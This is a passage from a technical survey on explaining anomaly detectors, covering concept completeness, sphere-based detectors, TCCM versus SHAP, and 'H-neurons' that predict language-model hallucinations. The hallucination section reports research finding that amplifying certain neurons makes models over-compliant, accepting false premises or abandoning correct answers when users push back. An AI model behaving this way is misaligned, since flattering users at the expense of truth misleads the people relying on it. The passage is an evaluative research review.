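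The researchers could test the maps by setting the four channels to their class averages in a flagged image and recalculating S(x). If the alarm stopped, those channels would control it. If it continued in most flagged images, the maps would describe something true about the classifier but would not explain the alarm. The researchers report neither this test nor any other numerical test of the explanations.

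### Measuring whether an explanation preserves a detector's decisions

In an earlier study, *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2022) did measure how well their explanations accounted for a detector's behaviour. They explained alarms with concepts, which are directions in a classifier's feature space that a person may be able to recognise, such as "furry dog skin". They then tested whether the detector would still work using only those concepts.

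First, they replaced each image's features with its scores on a set of concepts. A small network then tried to rebuild the original features from those scores. They passed the rebuilt features through the unchanged remainder of the classifier and the detector, and calculated

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (original AUROC − 0.5)

Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve. If a detector's AUROC falls from 90% to 80%, its completeness is 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75.

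The classifier in their experiments recognised 50 kinds of animal, and the unfamiliar images showed places. They tested five detectors with two sets of concepts. One set came from an earlier method based only on the classifier, and the other from their own method, which also trains the concepts to reproduce the detector's scores.

| Detector | Concepts learned for the classifier | Concepts learned for the detector too |
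|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.774 | 0.960 |
| ODIN | 0.742 | 0.973 |
| Generalized ODIN | 0.769 | 0.971 |
| Energy | 0.671 | 0.943 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.715 | 0.961 |

The classifier's concepts preserved at least 97.7% of its accuracy above guessing, but only 67% to 77% of the detectors' performance above guessing. So concepts that explain almost everything about how a network classifies images can still miss much of what a detector uses. This is a reason for caution about NERO's maps, which show the channels most relevant to classification.

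Choi and colleagues also used their concepts to examine single images. In one case, the classifier mistook a horse for a collie, and the detector flagged the image, whose concept scores differed clearly from those of ordinary collies. The pattern was also unusual for a horse, so the researchers suggested adding more varied horses to the training data. In another case, the detector accepted an unfamiliar image as a collie, and the image scored as highly on "furry dog skin" as collies normally do. An engineer can act on explanations like these more easily than on a list of numbered neurons.

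Detection completeness compares two AUROCs, so it could be 1 even if the detector flagged different images after the replacement, as long as it made equally many ranking mistakes. Choi and colleagues reduced this risk by penalising differences between each image's two scores during training, and the resulting score distributions matched closely. High completeness also means only that the concept scores contain enough information to rebuild what the detector needs, and the original detector may use that information in a different form. The researchers didn't test whether people understood the concepts or found them useful.

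Later work on explaining detectors doesn't appear to use the measure. Computing time may be one reason. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) notes that a similar measure for classifiers can take a long time to compute because it requires training the network that rebuilds the features. Choi and colleagues also needed a separate collection of unfamiliar images to learn their concepts, which an engineer may not have.

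Still, a version of the test would suit NERO well. An engineer could keep the four channels shown in the maps, rebuild the other 508 from them and run NERO again. If its AUROC were still nearly as far above 50% as before, the maps would include most of the information that NERO needs.

### Critical neurons in intrusion detection

Researchers have also looked for important neurons in networks that detect attacks on computers. *Explainable AI for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) examined a classifier that labels network traffic as harmless or malicious using 78 features, such as packet size. The classifier was right 98.7% of the time. The study looked for its critical neurons, meaning those that carry the most information about its output.

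*NeuCEPT* (2022) introduced a method for neural networks that compares each neuron with a decoy. The decoy's activations are correlated with the other neurons in the same way as the original neuron's, but provide no extra information about the output. A neuron counts as critical if it is clearly more informative than its decoy. *NeuCEPT* found that critical neurons were often not the most active ones, and that attribution methods normally missed them because their average activation was low. If the same is true of endoscopy classifiers, NERO's top four channels could leave out neurons that matter.

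The intrusion study used t-SNE to plot the activations of the ten most critical neurons in each layer. Samples of four kinds of attack formed fairly distinct groups, although the classifier had learned only to separate harmless traffic from malicious traffic. The clusters that an algorithm found in the last hidden layer's plot matched the true kinds of attack moderately well, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.52, where random grouping gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. Some kinds of attack formed two clusters, which was one reason the score was not higher.

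This could be more useful to a security analyst than an alarm alone, since a port scan and a password-guessing attack need different responses. But these four attacks were chosen partly because they were easy to distinguish, and they may already form separate groups in the 78 input features. Clustering those features directly would show whether the neurons add anything. The study also didn't compare the critical neurons with ten random ones, or switch any of them off to see whether the classifier stopped detecting an attack.

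## Detectors built so that their scores can be read directly

LAKE, RangeAD and NERO all use neurons from networks trained for another task, although Li and colleagues call LAKE's interpretability intrinsic. Engineers can instead design a detector so that people can follow how it calculates its score.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) made an influential argument for building models this way. A separate explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the black box. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user doesn't know which. Even an explanation that reproduces every prediction may use inputs that the model doesn't. In Rudin's example, a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race,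 so an explanation based on race could match the predictions well, even though the model never uses it. Interpretable models avoid this problem because their explanations are "faithful to what the model actually computes".

Rudin rejects the view, held by many researchers, that such models are less accurate, at least for data whose columns are already meaningful. For example, COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences had similar error rates to COMPAS.

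Rudin also describes a spectrum from models that people can understand completely to models with only light constraints on their form. A detector's position on this spectrum depends on which of its parts are readable.

### Enclosing normal data in a sphere

In IMD-AD, a detector that Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection*, introduced, the readable part is the last step. It builds on DeepSVDD, one of the methods compared with RangeAD. DeepSVDD trains a network to turn each normal input x into a feature vector φ(x) close to a centre c. It then draws a sphere of radius R around the centre (a hypersphere, if there are more than three features) and scores each input by

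s(x) = |φ(x) − c|² − R²

A positive score means that the input lies outside the sphere.

A network trained only on normal data can learn to turn every input, normal or not, into the same vector, a failure called hypersphere collapse. The distances are then all zero and the sphere shrinks to a point, which satisfies the training goal perfectly but makes the detector useless.

IMD-AD uses a few labelled anomalies to prevent collapse, in which the network maps every input to the centre of the sphere. Training pushes normal examples inside a sphere of radius R and anomalies outside a larger sphere with the same centre and radius √(R² + ρ²). It also rewards a large margin ρ. A collapsed network can't achieve a large margin because it places the anomalies at the centre, inside the larger sphere. The detector flags inputs that fall outside a boundary set between the two spheres.

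Yang and colleagues then prove that the centre and radius are equivalent to the weights of the network's final layer. Expanding the square in the score gives

|φ − c|² − R² = |φ|² − 2c·φ + |c|² − R²

A final layer with weights w and bias b computes w·φ + b. If w = −2c and b = |c|² − R², this output equals |φ − c|² − R² without the |φ|² term. A user can then read off the centre as c = −w/2 and, because training also pushes the centre towards length 1, the squared radius as R² = 1 − b.

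For example, if w = (−1.2, −1.6) and b = 0.75, the centre is (0.6, 0.8) and the radius is 0.5. Two inputs might then give:

| Feature vector | Final-layer output | Squared length of the vector | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1.25 | 1 | −0.25 |
| (−0.2, 1.4) | −1.25 | 2 | 0.75 |

The final layer gives the same output for both inputs, although the first is at the centre of the sphere and the second is twice the radius from the centre. The layer's weights describe the sphere, but its output alone doesn't show whether an input is inside it.

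The equivalence follows from ordinary algebra and holds for any detector that measures squared distance from a centre. Its main benefit is that training can adjust the centre and radius together with the other weights. DeepSVDD usually estimates them separately, taking the centre from the average output of the untrained network.

### What the sphere leaves hidden

A user of IMD-AD can read the centre, the radius, the margin and each input's distance from the boundary. The training settings ν and ν₁, which the engineer chooses, also have a clear meaning. Yang and colleagues show that the share of normal training examples outside the inner sphere stays below (ν + 1)ν₁. With ν = 0.5 and ν₁ = 0.1, the limit is 15%. This limit is useful to know before deploying a detector, but it applies to the training set as a whole and doesn't explain any single alarm.

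The squared distance also splits exactly into one term per feature, (φₖ − cₖ)². But like LAKE's channels, the features have no stated meaning, and the layers below the sphere that produce them are as hard to read as any other network's. Rotating the feature vectors and the centre together leaves every distance unchanged, so the score gives no reason to prefer one set of features over another.

The plots that illustrate IMD-AD show normal points inside a circle and anomalies outside it. They come from networks restricted to two features. A similar plot for a network with 100 features would have to leave out most of what determines the distance. Heat maps for handwritten digits show which strokes raise or lower the score, but these come from GradCAM, a post-hoc method.

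IMD-AD detected anomalies better than DeepSVDD on the photographs of CIFAR-10, with an average AUROC of 83.4% compared with 64.8%. However, its training included a random 10% of the anomalous data, so it had probably seen examples of every kind of anomaly in the test. The researchers found that adding these examples to DeepSVDD's training clearly improved it, so the readable sphere isn't the only reason for the gain.

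Rudin's own example of an interpretable image classifier has a similar structure, with a layer of prototypes added to the end of a deep network. To classify a bird, the network compares parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities. These comparisons are the model's actual computations, as Rudin says, but the network measures similarity with learned features. A user who sees that two heads matched therefore can't tell whether the match came from the beak, the colour or the leaves in the background.

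A natural reply to Rudin is therefore that a detector is only partly interpretable if its last step is readable but its features are not. *Interpretability from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a system for marking students' answers in which the intermediate features must also be readable and correspond to identifiable parts of the answer. An examiner who disagrees with one of these features can correct it and recalculate the mark. A user of IMD-AD could not correct its features this way, because nobody knows what their correct values would be.

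Making the lower features readable afterwards is difficult. *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to PatchCore, a detector that compares image patches with stored normal ones. A sparse autoencoder approximates each feature vector with a combination of a few learned features, which people can often describe, and leaves a remainder that has no description. PatchCore's average AUROC was 87.2% with the full vectors, 83.7% with only the approximation and 87.0% with only the remainder, so the remainder was enough for almost all of the detector's performance.

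### TCCM and a score for each column

A detector can avoid unnamed features in its final score by measuring deviations in the input columns themselves. Time-conditioned contraction matching (TCCM) does this for tables. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind LAKE, adapted it from flow matching in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*. Flow matching is a technique for generating data in which a network learns the direction and speed at which points should move.

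TCCM first rescales every column so that its average over the normal training rows is 0. Its network f then receives a row z and a time t, and learns to output −z, the arrow that would carry the row back to the origin. It sees only normal rows during training, so it should do this well for normal rows and badly for unusual ones. The score is the length of the error:

S(z) = |f(z, t) + z|, with t = 1

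Suppose a payment has the rescaled values 4 for its amount and 1 for its hour, and the network outputs −1 and −0.8. The errors are 3 and 0.2, so the squared score is 9 + 0.04 = 9.04, and the amount accounts for more than 99% of it. An operator can read this split without knowing anything about the 256 neurons in each hidden layer.

Li and colleagues compared TCCM with 44 other detectors on 47 datasets. TCCM had the best average AUROC rank, 5.7, although its lead over the next nine was not statistically significant. So the readable split doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much.

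The evidence that the split identifies the right columns is weaker. In one demonstration, the researchers trained TCCM on pictures of the digit 1 and tested it on the digit 7, treating each pixel as a column. The largest errors lay along the 7's horizontal stroke. This result makes the explanation plausible but doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful.

They also built tables of independent columns, then added between 15 and 20 standard deviations to one, two or three columns of each anomaly. The columns with the largest errors were exactly the altered ones in at least 99.6% of cases. The test was easy because anyone could find the altered columns by looking for the largest numbers in the row. *A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (2020) used a harder test that changed values by only 1 to 2 units.

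Independent columns also avoid the main difficulty with this kind of explanation, which is that the error for one column depends on the network's output, and that output depends on all the columns. *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection* (2019) points out that, in detectors that try to reproduce their input, a large error in one feature may come from unusual behaviour in another. The same applies to TCCM, because its error is the difference between the row and the negative of the network's output.

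Suppose two columns are always equal in normal rows, and the network has learned to use only the first, so that f(z) = (−z₁, −z₁). The errors are zero for normal rows such as (1, 1) and (3, 3). If someone mistypes the first value of (1, 1), making it (3, 1), the output is (−3, −3) and the errors are 0 and −2. TCCM's split describes this calculation correctly, but it attributes the whole error to the second column, so an operator relying on it would miss the mistake in the first.

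### A student's comparison of TCCM with SHAP

*Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026), a bachelor thesis at Leiden University, compares TCCM's own explanations with those of SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method. SHAP replaces some of a row's values with values from normal rows, in many combinations, and calculates how much each column contributes to the change in the score. Matthijs van Leeuwen, one of the thesis's two supervisors, also co-wrote the TCCM paper.

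The four datasets were celeba, which lists attributes of faces and treats baldness as the anomaly; cover, on forest types; magic.gamma, on simulated telescope signals; and UNSW-NB15, on simulated network attacks. For each dataset, Szekeres-Kovács took the rows with the highest TCCM scores, averaged each column's importance across those rows, and ranked the columns. The same procedure with SHAP gave a second ranking.

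The thesis compares the two top-ten lists with rank-biased overlap, which adds up the share of columns the lists have in common at each depth from 1 to 10, giving more weight to the top of the lists. Identical lists would score only 0.65, not the 1 that the thesis treats as perfect agreement, because the calculation stops at depth 10, where the weights add up to 0.65. The last column of the table below gives the average score for two random rankings.

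| Dataset | Columns | TCCM's AUROC | Overlap with SHAP | Overlap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| celeba | 39 | 64.5% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| cover | 10 | 97.7% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| magic.gamma | 10 | 80.8% | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 290 | 99.7% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The rankings agreed no better than chance on celeba. On the other three datasets, agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The thesis describes the agreement on UNSW-NB15 as weaker than on cover and magic.gamma, but that is mainly because the lists for those two datasets are drawn from only ten columns and easily overlap by chance.

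It also reports a significant negative correlation of −0.62 for celeba, which would mean that the columns TCCM ranks highly tend to rank low in SHAP. This is probably an artefact of giving rank 11 to any column missing from a top-ten list. The two lists here share only two columns, so almost every column has a top-ten rank in one list and rank 11 in the other, which makes the correlation negative even if the full rankings are unrelated.

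Szekeres-Kovács concludes that the disagreement doesn't show that one method is right and the other wrong. The thesis recommends using TCCM's own explanations as the main source when TCCM detects anomalies well, and adding SHAP when it doesn't. The conclusion is sound, but the recommendation is more speculative because the thesis never tests whether changing the columns TCCM identifies lowers the score more than changing those SHAP identifies.

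Averaging over thousands of rows also hides differences in how the methods explain individual alarms. Suppose TCCM attributes one payment's alarm to the amount and another's to the hour, while SHAP does the reverse. The two methods give different explanations for both payments, but their averages are identical.

### Why can both explanations be right?

The mistyped row, (3, 1), shows how two explanations can disagree without either being wrong. TCCM's score for it is the difference between the two columns, |3 − 1| = 2, and all of the error is in the second column. SHAP's attribution depends on the normal row it uses for comparison. If that row is (1, 1), changing the first value to 3 raises the score from 0 to 2, so SHAP attributes the whole score to the first column. If it is (3, 3), changing the second value to 1 raises the score by the same amount, so SHAP attributes it all to the second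 column. If it is (2, 2), SHAP attributes half the score to each column.

All these answers correctly describe the same detector. TCCM's split shows where the error appeared, and SHAP shows which departures from a chosen normal row produced it. An operator who knew that the correct row was (1, 1) would find SHAP's first answer most useful, but operators usually don't know the correct row.

Real datasets seldom include a correct explanation to check against. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls the true explanation "fundamentally ill-defined" for such data, because a model may rely on features that people don't expect. On celeba, TCCM's top columns were arched eyebrows, a fringe and blurriness, while SHAP's were chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin. SHAP's list sounds more relevant to baldness, but TCCM detected baldness poorly, so a faithful explanation of its alarms might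 well sound irrelevant.

Planting anomalies in known columns helps test explanations, but the test isn't conclusive. *AttributionLab* (2023) notes that even when researchers control which features are linked to the answer, the network may not use them. An explanation that misses the planted column might therefore describe the network correctly.

Changing the inputs gives more direct evidence. *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) tests a detector whose hidden units are built from intervals on the input columns. When the researchers took normal rows and moved values in the highest-ranked columns outside their intervals, the anomaly score rose 1.5 times as much on average as when they changed random columns. The highest-ranked columns had the larger effect in 69% of rows. The explanations are therefore informative on average, although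 random columns mattered at least as much in the other rows.

### What named inputs add

An operator can check a named column, but not an entry in RangeAD's list of neurons. If TCCM attributes most of a payment's score to its amount, the operator can ask the customer about it or find that someone typed an extra zero. The operator can also notice when an alarm has a suspicious basis. On UNSW-NB15, the top columns included the addresses of particular computers in the simulation, which would be useless for recognising attacks from anywhere else.

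An operator who knows a detector's columns can also see what it leaves out, which a list of neurons doesn't show. Rudin observes that COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, and that some judges may not realise this. If a bank's table has no column for whether the customer is travelling, the operator knows to take that into account separately.

When a score can be split into contributions that add up, the operator can also see how much of it a short explanation covers, such as two columns that account for 95% of the squared score. The explanation isn't always short. In the interval-based detector, an average of 10.8 of the 20 columns were needed to explain 80% of a flagged row's score.

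TCCM's shares add up, but each one can depend on every column. In a truly additive model, each share depends only on its own column. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) describes such models as sums of separate functions, one for each feature:

S(z) = h₁(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + …

In an additive model, if the amount's share is 3, changing the hour can't alter it, and the operator can calculate exactly how much the score would fall with a different amount. Unlike TCCM's split, this shows both where the score came from and how changing a value would change it. However, an additive model can't represent relationships between columns. The mismatched rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) must have the same total score as the normal rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), because both pairs contain the same values in each column. An additive detector therefore can't score both mismatched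 rows higher than both normal ones.

*uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026) describes a compromise, a detector that looks for broken relationships between a few hidden dimensions, each of which is a weighted sum of the original columns. An engineer can use the weights to trace a deviation in a hidden dimension back to the columns. In one example, the trace led mainly to measurements of vegetation, such as near-infrared reflectance. IMD-AD's features can't be traced back so simply, because they come from several nonlinear layers.

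Named inputs help most when each one means something by itself, as the amount of a payment does. In a photograph of a bottle, where the brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, dividing the anomaly score among the pixels can show an inspector where the bottle looks unusual, as a heat map does. The inspector still has to work out whether the unusual patch is a crack or a reflection.

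## Neurons that predict hallucinations in language models

A language model's false answer may contain nothing unusual. "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is as fluent as the same sentence with Honolulu, his actual birthplace. Researchers call plausible but false outputs hallucinations. One way to catch them without looking up the facts is to check the model's internal state for abnormalities as it answers, which Hinkamp and colleagues suggested as a future use for RangeAD. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict its hallucinations.

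Their detector learns from answers labelled true or false, whereas LAKE and RangeAD learn only from normal inputs. An alarm from their detector therefore means that the model's state resembles its state during earlier false answers, not just that the state is unfamiliar.

### From sampled answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues took general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset and had the model answer each one ten times, with some randomness in its choice of words. They kept 1,000 questions that it answered correctly every time and 1,000 that it answered wrongly every time, leaving out those that produced replies like "I don't know". This removes lucky guesses and slips, but it also means that the true and false answers belong to different questions, one group easy for the model and the other hard.

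Another language model, GPT-4o, then marked the words that state the answer, such as "Honolulu" in "The answer is Honolulu".

The next step measures how much each neuron inside the MLPs contributes at each word. A neuron multiplies its activation z by its own list of output weights w and adds the result to the MLP's output h. The measure, called CETT, is

CETT = |z| × |w| / |h|

where |w| and |h| are the lengths of the vectors. Suppose an MLP has two neurons. The first has an activation of 1.5 and output weights (2, 0), so it adds (3, 0). The second has an activation of 2 and output weights (0, 2), so it adds (0, 4). The output is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the two CETT values are 0.6 and 0.8.

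Gao and colleagues describe CETT as the fraction of the information flow that comes from a neuron, but these two fractions add up to 1.4. If the second neuron's output weights were (−1, 0), it would add (−2, 0), the output would be (1, 0), and the CETT values would be 3 and 2. CETT measures the size of what a neuron adds, but not its direction or whether other neurons cancel it.

For each response, the researchers averaged every neuron's CETT over the answer words and, separately, over the remaining words. They gave the label 1 only to the answer words of false responses and the label 0 to everything else, so that the classifier would ignore neurons that are active in any answer or throughout a response. (The printed formula has the labels for true and false answers the wrong way round, but the text makes the intention clear.)

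The classifier is a logistic regression. It computes a score s = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …, where xⱼ is neuron j's average CETT and θⱼ is its weight, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty:

λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

This is called an L1 penalty, and it pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons.

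A larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the language model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Good performance on TriviaQA under suppression is therefore partly a result of how they chose the neurons.

### How well do the neurons predict errors?

Gao and colleagues tested six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. This time they sampled one response per question and used equal numbers of true and false responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Besides TriviaQA, the tests included web questions from NQ-Open, biomedical questions from BioASQ, and questions about things that don't exist.

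The H-neurons usually predict hallucinations more accurately than random neurons. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, put the original accuracy gaps at about 15 percentage points on TriviaQA and BioASQ and 11 on NQ-Open. But in at least one case, on questions about nonexistent things, the H-neurons of Llama-3.1-8B were only 43.1% accurate, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

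Others have reproduced the basic result. Nguyen repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B in *We Scaled 38 Hallucination Neurons* and reached 76.5% accuracy on held-out questions with 38 of the model's 348,160 neurons (about 0.01%). Cavus and colleagues used stricter labels on the same model and trained a separate classifier for each collection of questions. These classifiers used four to nine neurons each and had AUROCs of 81.1% on TriviaQA, 97.4% on BioASQ and 62.8% on NQ-Open.

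### Why another set of neurons might work as well

Suppose two neurons, A and B, always have equal CETT values, which tend to be higher for false answers. A classifier that multiplies this shared value by 2 could divide that weight between A and B in several ways.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Score when both CETTs are 3 | L1 penalty (λ = 1) | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
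| 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

All three classifiers make identical predictions and have the same L1 penalty, so training doesn't favour any of them. If training produces the classifier in the first row, the researcher reports that A is a hallucination neuron and B is not.

Real neurons are rarely identical, but strong correlation causes a similar problem. *Sparse Learning for Variable Selection with Structures and Nonlinearities* (2019) notes that the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, picks one of several highly correlated inputs fairly arbitrarily and may pick another after a small change in the training data. The selection also depends on the scale of the inputs. If B's CETT were always twice A's, a weight of 1 on B would have the same effect as a weight of 2 on A at half the penalty, so the classifier would use B rather than A even though B carried no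 extra information.

A penalty on squared weights, called L2, would favour the last row, splitting the weight between the neurons. For linear regression, *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) points out that adding any amount of L2 penalty to the L1 penalty makes the solution unique. But a unique solution only determines the classifier's weights, and can't show whether A or B matters to the language model.

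Cavus and colleagues checked whether this problem affects H-neurons. Of the 22 they selected in Gemma 3 4B across three collections, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had left out. When they refitted the classifier with an L2 penalty and took the same number of top-ranked neurons, at most a quarter of the original neurons reappeared, and none did on NQ-Open.

They also refitted the original classifier on random resamples of the training data and compared the resulting lists of neurons using Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten that share six neurons score 6/14, or 0.43. The average similarities ranged from 0.45 to 0.69. The classifiers for NQ-Open and BioASQ had no neurons in common, but the one trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 80.9% on BioASQ.

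Nguyen found a similar instability in the neuron with the largest weight in the classifier. When Nguyen loosened the penalty, the classifier no longer used that neuron at all.

Even the number of neurons found to predict hallucinations depends on the set-up. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) fitted L1 classifiers to single layers of four models answering medical questions. The classifiers kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, roughly 15% to 27% of the layer. The claim that fewer than 0.1% of neurons predict hallucinations is therefore about how few are enough for prediction, and more neurons may carry the information.

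Which neurons rank highest also depends on the measure. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons once by activation and once by CETT. Detection worked almost equally well with either measure, but the two lists of the 50 most informative neurons had only one to four in common, depending on the model.

### Selected neurons, random neurons and whole layers

If many neurons carry the signal, a large enough random set should also work. *NeuroActiSep* (Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi, 2026) ranked neurons by how much their average contribution differed between true and false answers to one set of factual questions. It then trained classifiers on those neurons for other questions, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began answering.

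They compared these classifiers with probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal values. The probes read the same number of inputs from the residual stream after the last layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons gave AUROCs of 84.3%, 83.3% and 83.0% for the three models tested, while the residual stream gave 82.6%, 83.9% and 82.0%. The individual neurons therefore predicted hallucinations about as well as the residual stream did.

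On the questions used for the ranking, random sets of thousands of neurons did slightly better on average than selected sets of the same size in all three models. But with sets of 4 to 256 neurons, the selected ones beat random neurons from the same layers at every size on TriviaQA, and the lead was largest for the smallest sets. This fits the original result, since Gao and colleagues also used very small sets. Derogar Odolou and colleagues call their selected neurons "efficient coordinates" rather than the only carriers of the signal.

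Vankadaru and colleagues found the same pattern. Selection helped mainly below about 50 neurons and made almost no difference by about 300. The table gives their AUROCs, with a last column calculated from their published error counts.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Knowing only the collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 80.8% | 80.7% | 76.9% | 71.9% |
| Meditron | 79.6% | 78.9% | 78.2% | 77.0% |
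| PMC-LLaMA | 76.7% | 76.3% | 73.9% | 75.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 86.3% | 85.9% | 81.5% | 66.7% |

The last column matters because the researchers pooled four collections of questions that vary widely in difficulty. PMC-LLaMA, for example, was wrong on 75% of the questions from an American medical licensing exam but on 7% of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. A detector that recognised which collection a question came from, and gave every question in it the same score, would reach 75.8% for this model, compared with 76.7% for the selected neurons.

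So the neurons may mostly have been distinguishing exam questions from questions about papers, which a few hundred random neurons could probably do too. When the researchers trained and tested detectors within either of the two exam collections, the AUROC for PMC-LLaMA was at most 60%. The results for Llama-3.1 are more convincing, at 86% and 79% on those collections.

### What might the neurons be detecting?

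The original labels allow a similar shortcut. The model always answered one group of questions correctly and the other wrongly, so a neuron that responded to obscure subjects could separate the groups well without responding to the answer itself. The results from the end of the prompt make this more plausible, because a detector can predict many errors there, before the model has produced an answer. They aren't conclusive, because the model may already have determined its answer internally by then.

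Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that a model's internal states mainly show whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. They distinguish errors that draw on learned associations from errors that don't. A model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" may be using a strong association between Obama and Chicago that it learned in training, but it has no such association to use when it names a city for someone it knows nothing about.

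To tell the two apart, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the later words and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as driven by an association if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B made 1,406 such errors and 7,381 others.

Existing detectors separated association-driven errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 48% to 69%, compared with about 86% to 93% for other errors. An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. If 16% of the errors were association-driven, a detector that scored 60% on those and 90% on the rest would have an overall AUROC of about 85%. Association-driven errors made up 14% of the model's answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of its answers about the least popular.

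Cheang and colleagues didn't test H-neurons, and either kind of error could produce ten wrong answers to a question. But if H-neurons respond to failed recall, they should miss the Chicago error, because the model's recall seems to work normally there but produces the wrong city.

A general signal of falsehood should also work across subjects. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) used a simplified version of CETT to train classifiers on five models and six kinds of task, including trivia, law, science and finding vulnerabilities in code. The average AUROC was 78.3% on the kind of task a classifier was trained on and 56.3% on the others. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 21% on moral judgements, which means it usually ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones.

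Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons, but the tasks differ in more than knowledge. Labelling a financial phrase as positive or negative is classification, and a mistake there isn't an invented fact. A classifier could also learn which option the model tends to output when it is wrong. If most errors in one task are "yes" answers, neurons that promote "yes" will predict errors. In a task where most errors are "no" answers, the same neurons will predict correct answers, and the AUROC will fall below 50%. In Cavus and colleagues' study, which used only factual questions, every classifier scored above 50% on the other collections.

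### Turning the neurons up and down

Gao and colleagues tested what H-neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activations by numbers from 0 to 3 while the models were answering. They measured over-compliance, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of things such as the truth. An over-compliant model might accept a false premise in a question or abandon a correct answer because the user doubts it. Amplifying the neurons generally made the models more compliant, and suppressing them generally made the models less so. The researchers conclude that H-neurons encode a general disposition to comply and that hallucination is one result of it.

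They don't describe doing the same with random neurons, which would show whether any disturbance of this size has the effect. Nguyen did, and compliance stayed flat, so the effect seems specific to the selected neurons. However, the outcome changed for only 14% of the benchmark items at any strength, so these neurons didn't control the result for most individual answers.

The evidence that H-neurons control factual errors is much weaker. Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero in three models, and the error rate changed by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant advantage over control interventions in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although several had too few false answers for a reliable test.

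Cavus and colleagues found that suppressing the H-neurons in Gemma 3 4B significantly lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, from 49.6% to 47.2%. They say that random neurons didn't reproduce the effect, but they report that suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, a drop more than half as large.

A neuron could predict errors and cause compliance without representing falsehood. Suppose a neuron activates when the model recalls little about a subject, and makes the model more likely to give an answer anyway. Its activity would predict errors, because guesses are usually wrong, and amplifying it would make the model more likely to go along with a question it should challenge. But the neuron would be just as active when a guess was right, because it doesn't compare the answer with the facts.

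The questions that Gao and colleagues left out of the training data could test whether the neurons encode falsehood or respond to poor recall. If a model answers a question correctly four times out of ten, the right and wrong answers have the same subject and difficulty. Neurons that encode falsehood should be more active for the six wrong answers than for the four right ones, while neurons that respond to poor recall should be about equally active for both.

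Correlated neurons make causes even harder to identify. Suppose neuron A pushes the model to guess, while neuron B rises and falls with A but doesn't affect the answer. A classifier that uses B will detect errors as well as one that uses A, but scaling B won't change them. Another neuron could therefore still cause the errors even when an intervention on B fails.

The classifier's score for a flagged answer is easier to divide among neurons than LAKE's distance or NERO's score, because it is a sum in which neuron j contributes θⱼxⱼ. If A and B both have a CETT of 3 and the classifier gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 0, A contributes all 6 points. If another training run had given the weight to B instead, the answer would have received the same score, but the engineer would have blamed B. Both breakdowns would correctly explain why their own classifier flagged the answer, but not why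 the language model got it wrong.

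## What happens when the neurons are removed

A neuron can predict a network's errors without causing them, so its activation alone can't show whether the network relies on it. Researchers test this by removing neurons and measuring what gets worse. They did this with image classifiers long before they tried it on today's language models, and two of the best-known studies seem to contradict each other.

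### Selective neurons in image classifiers

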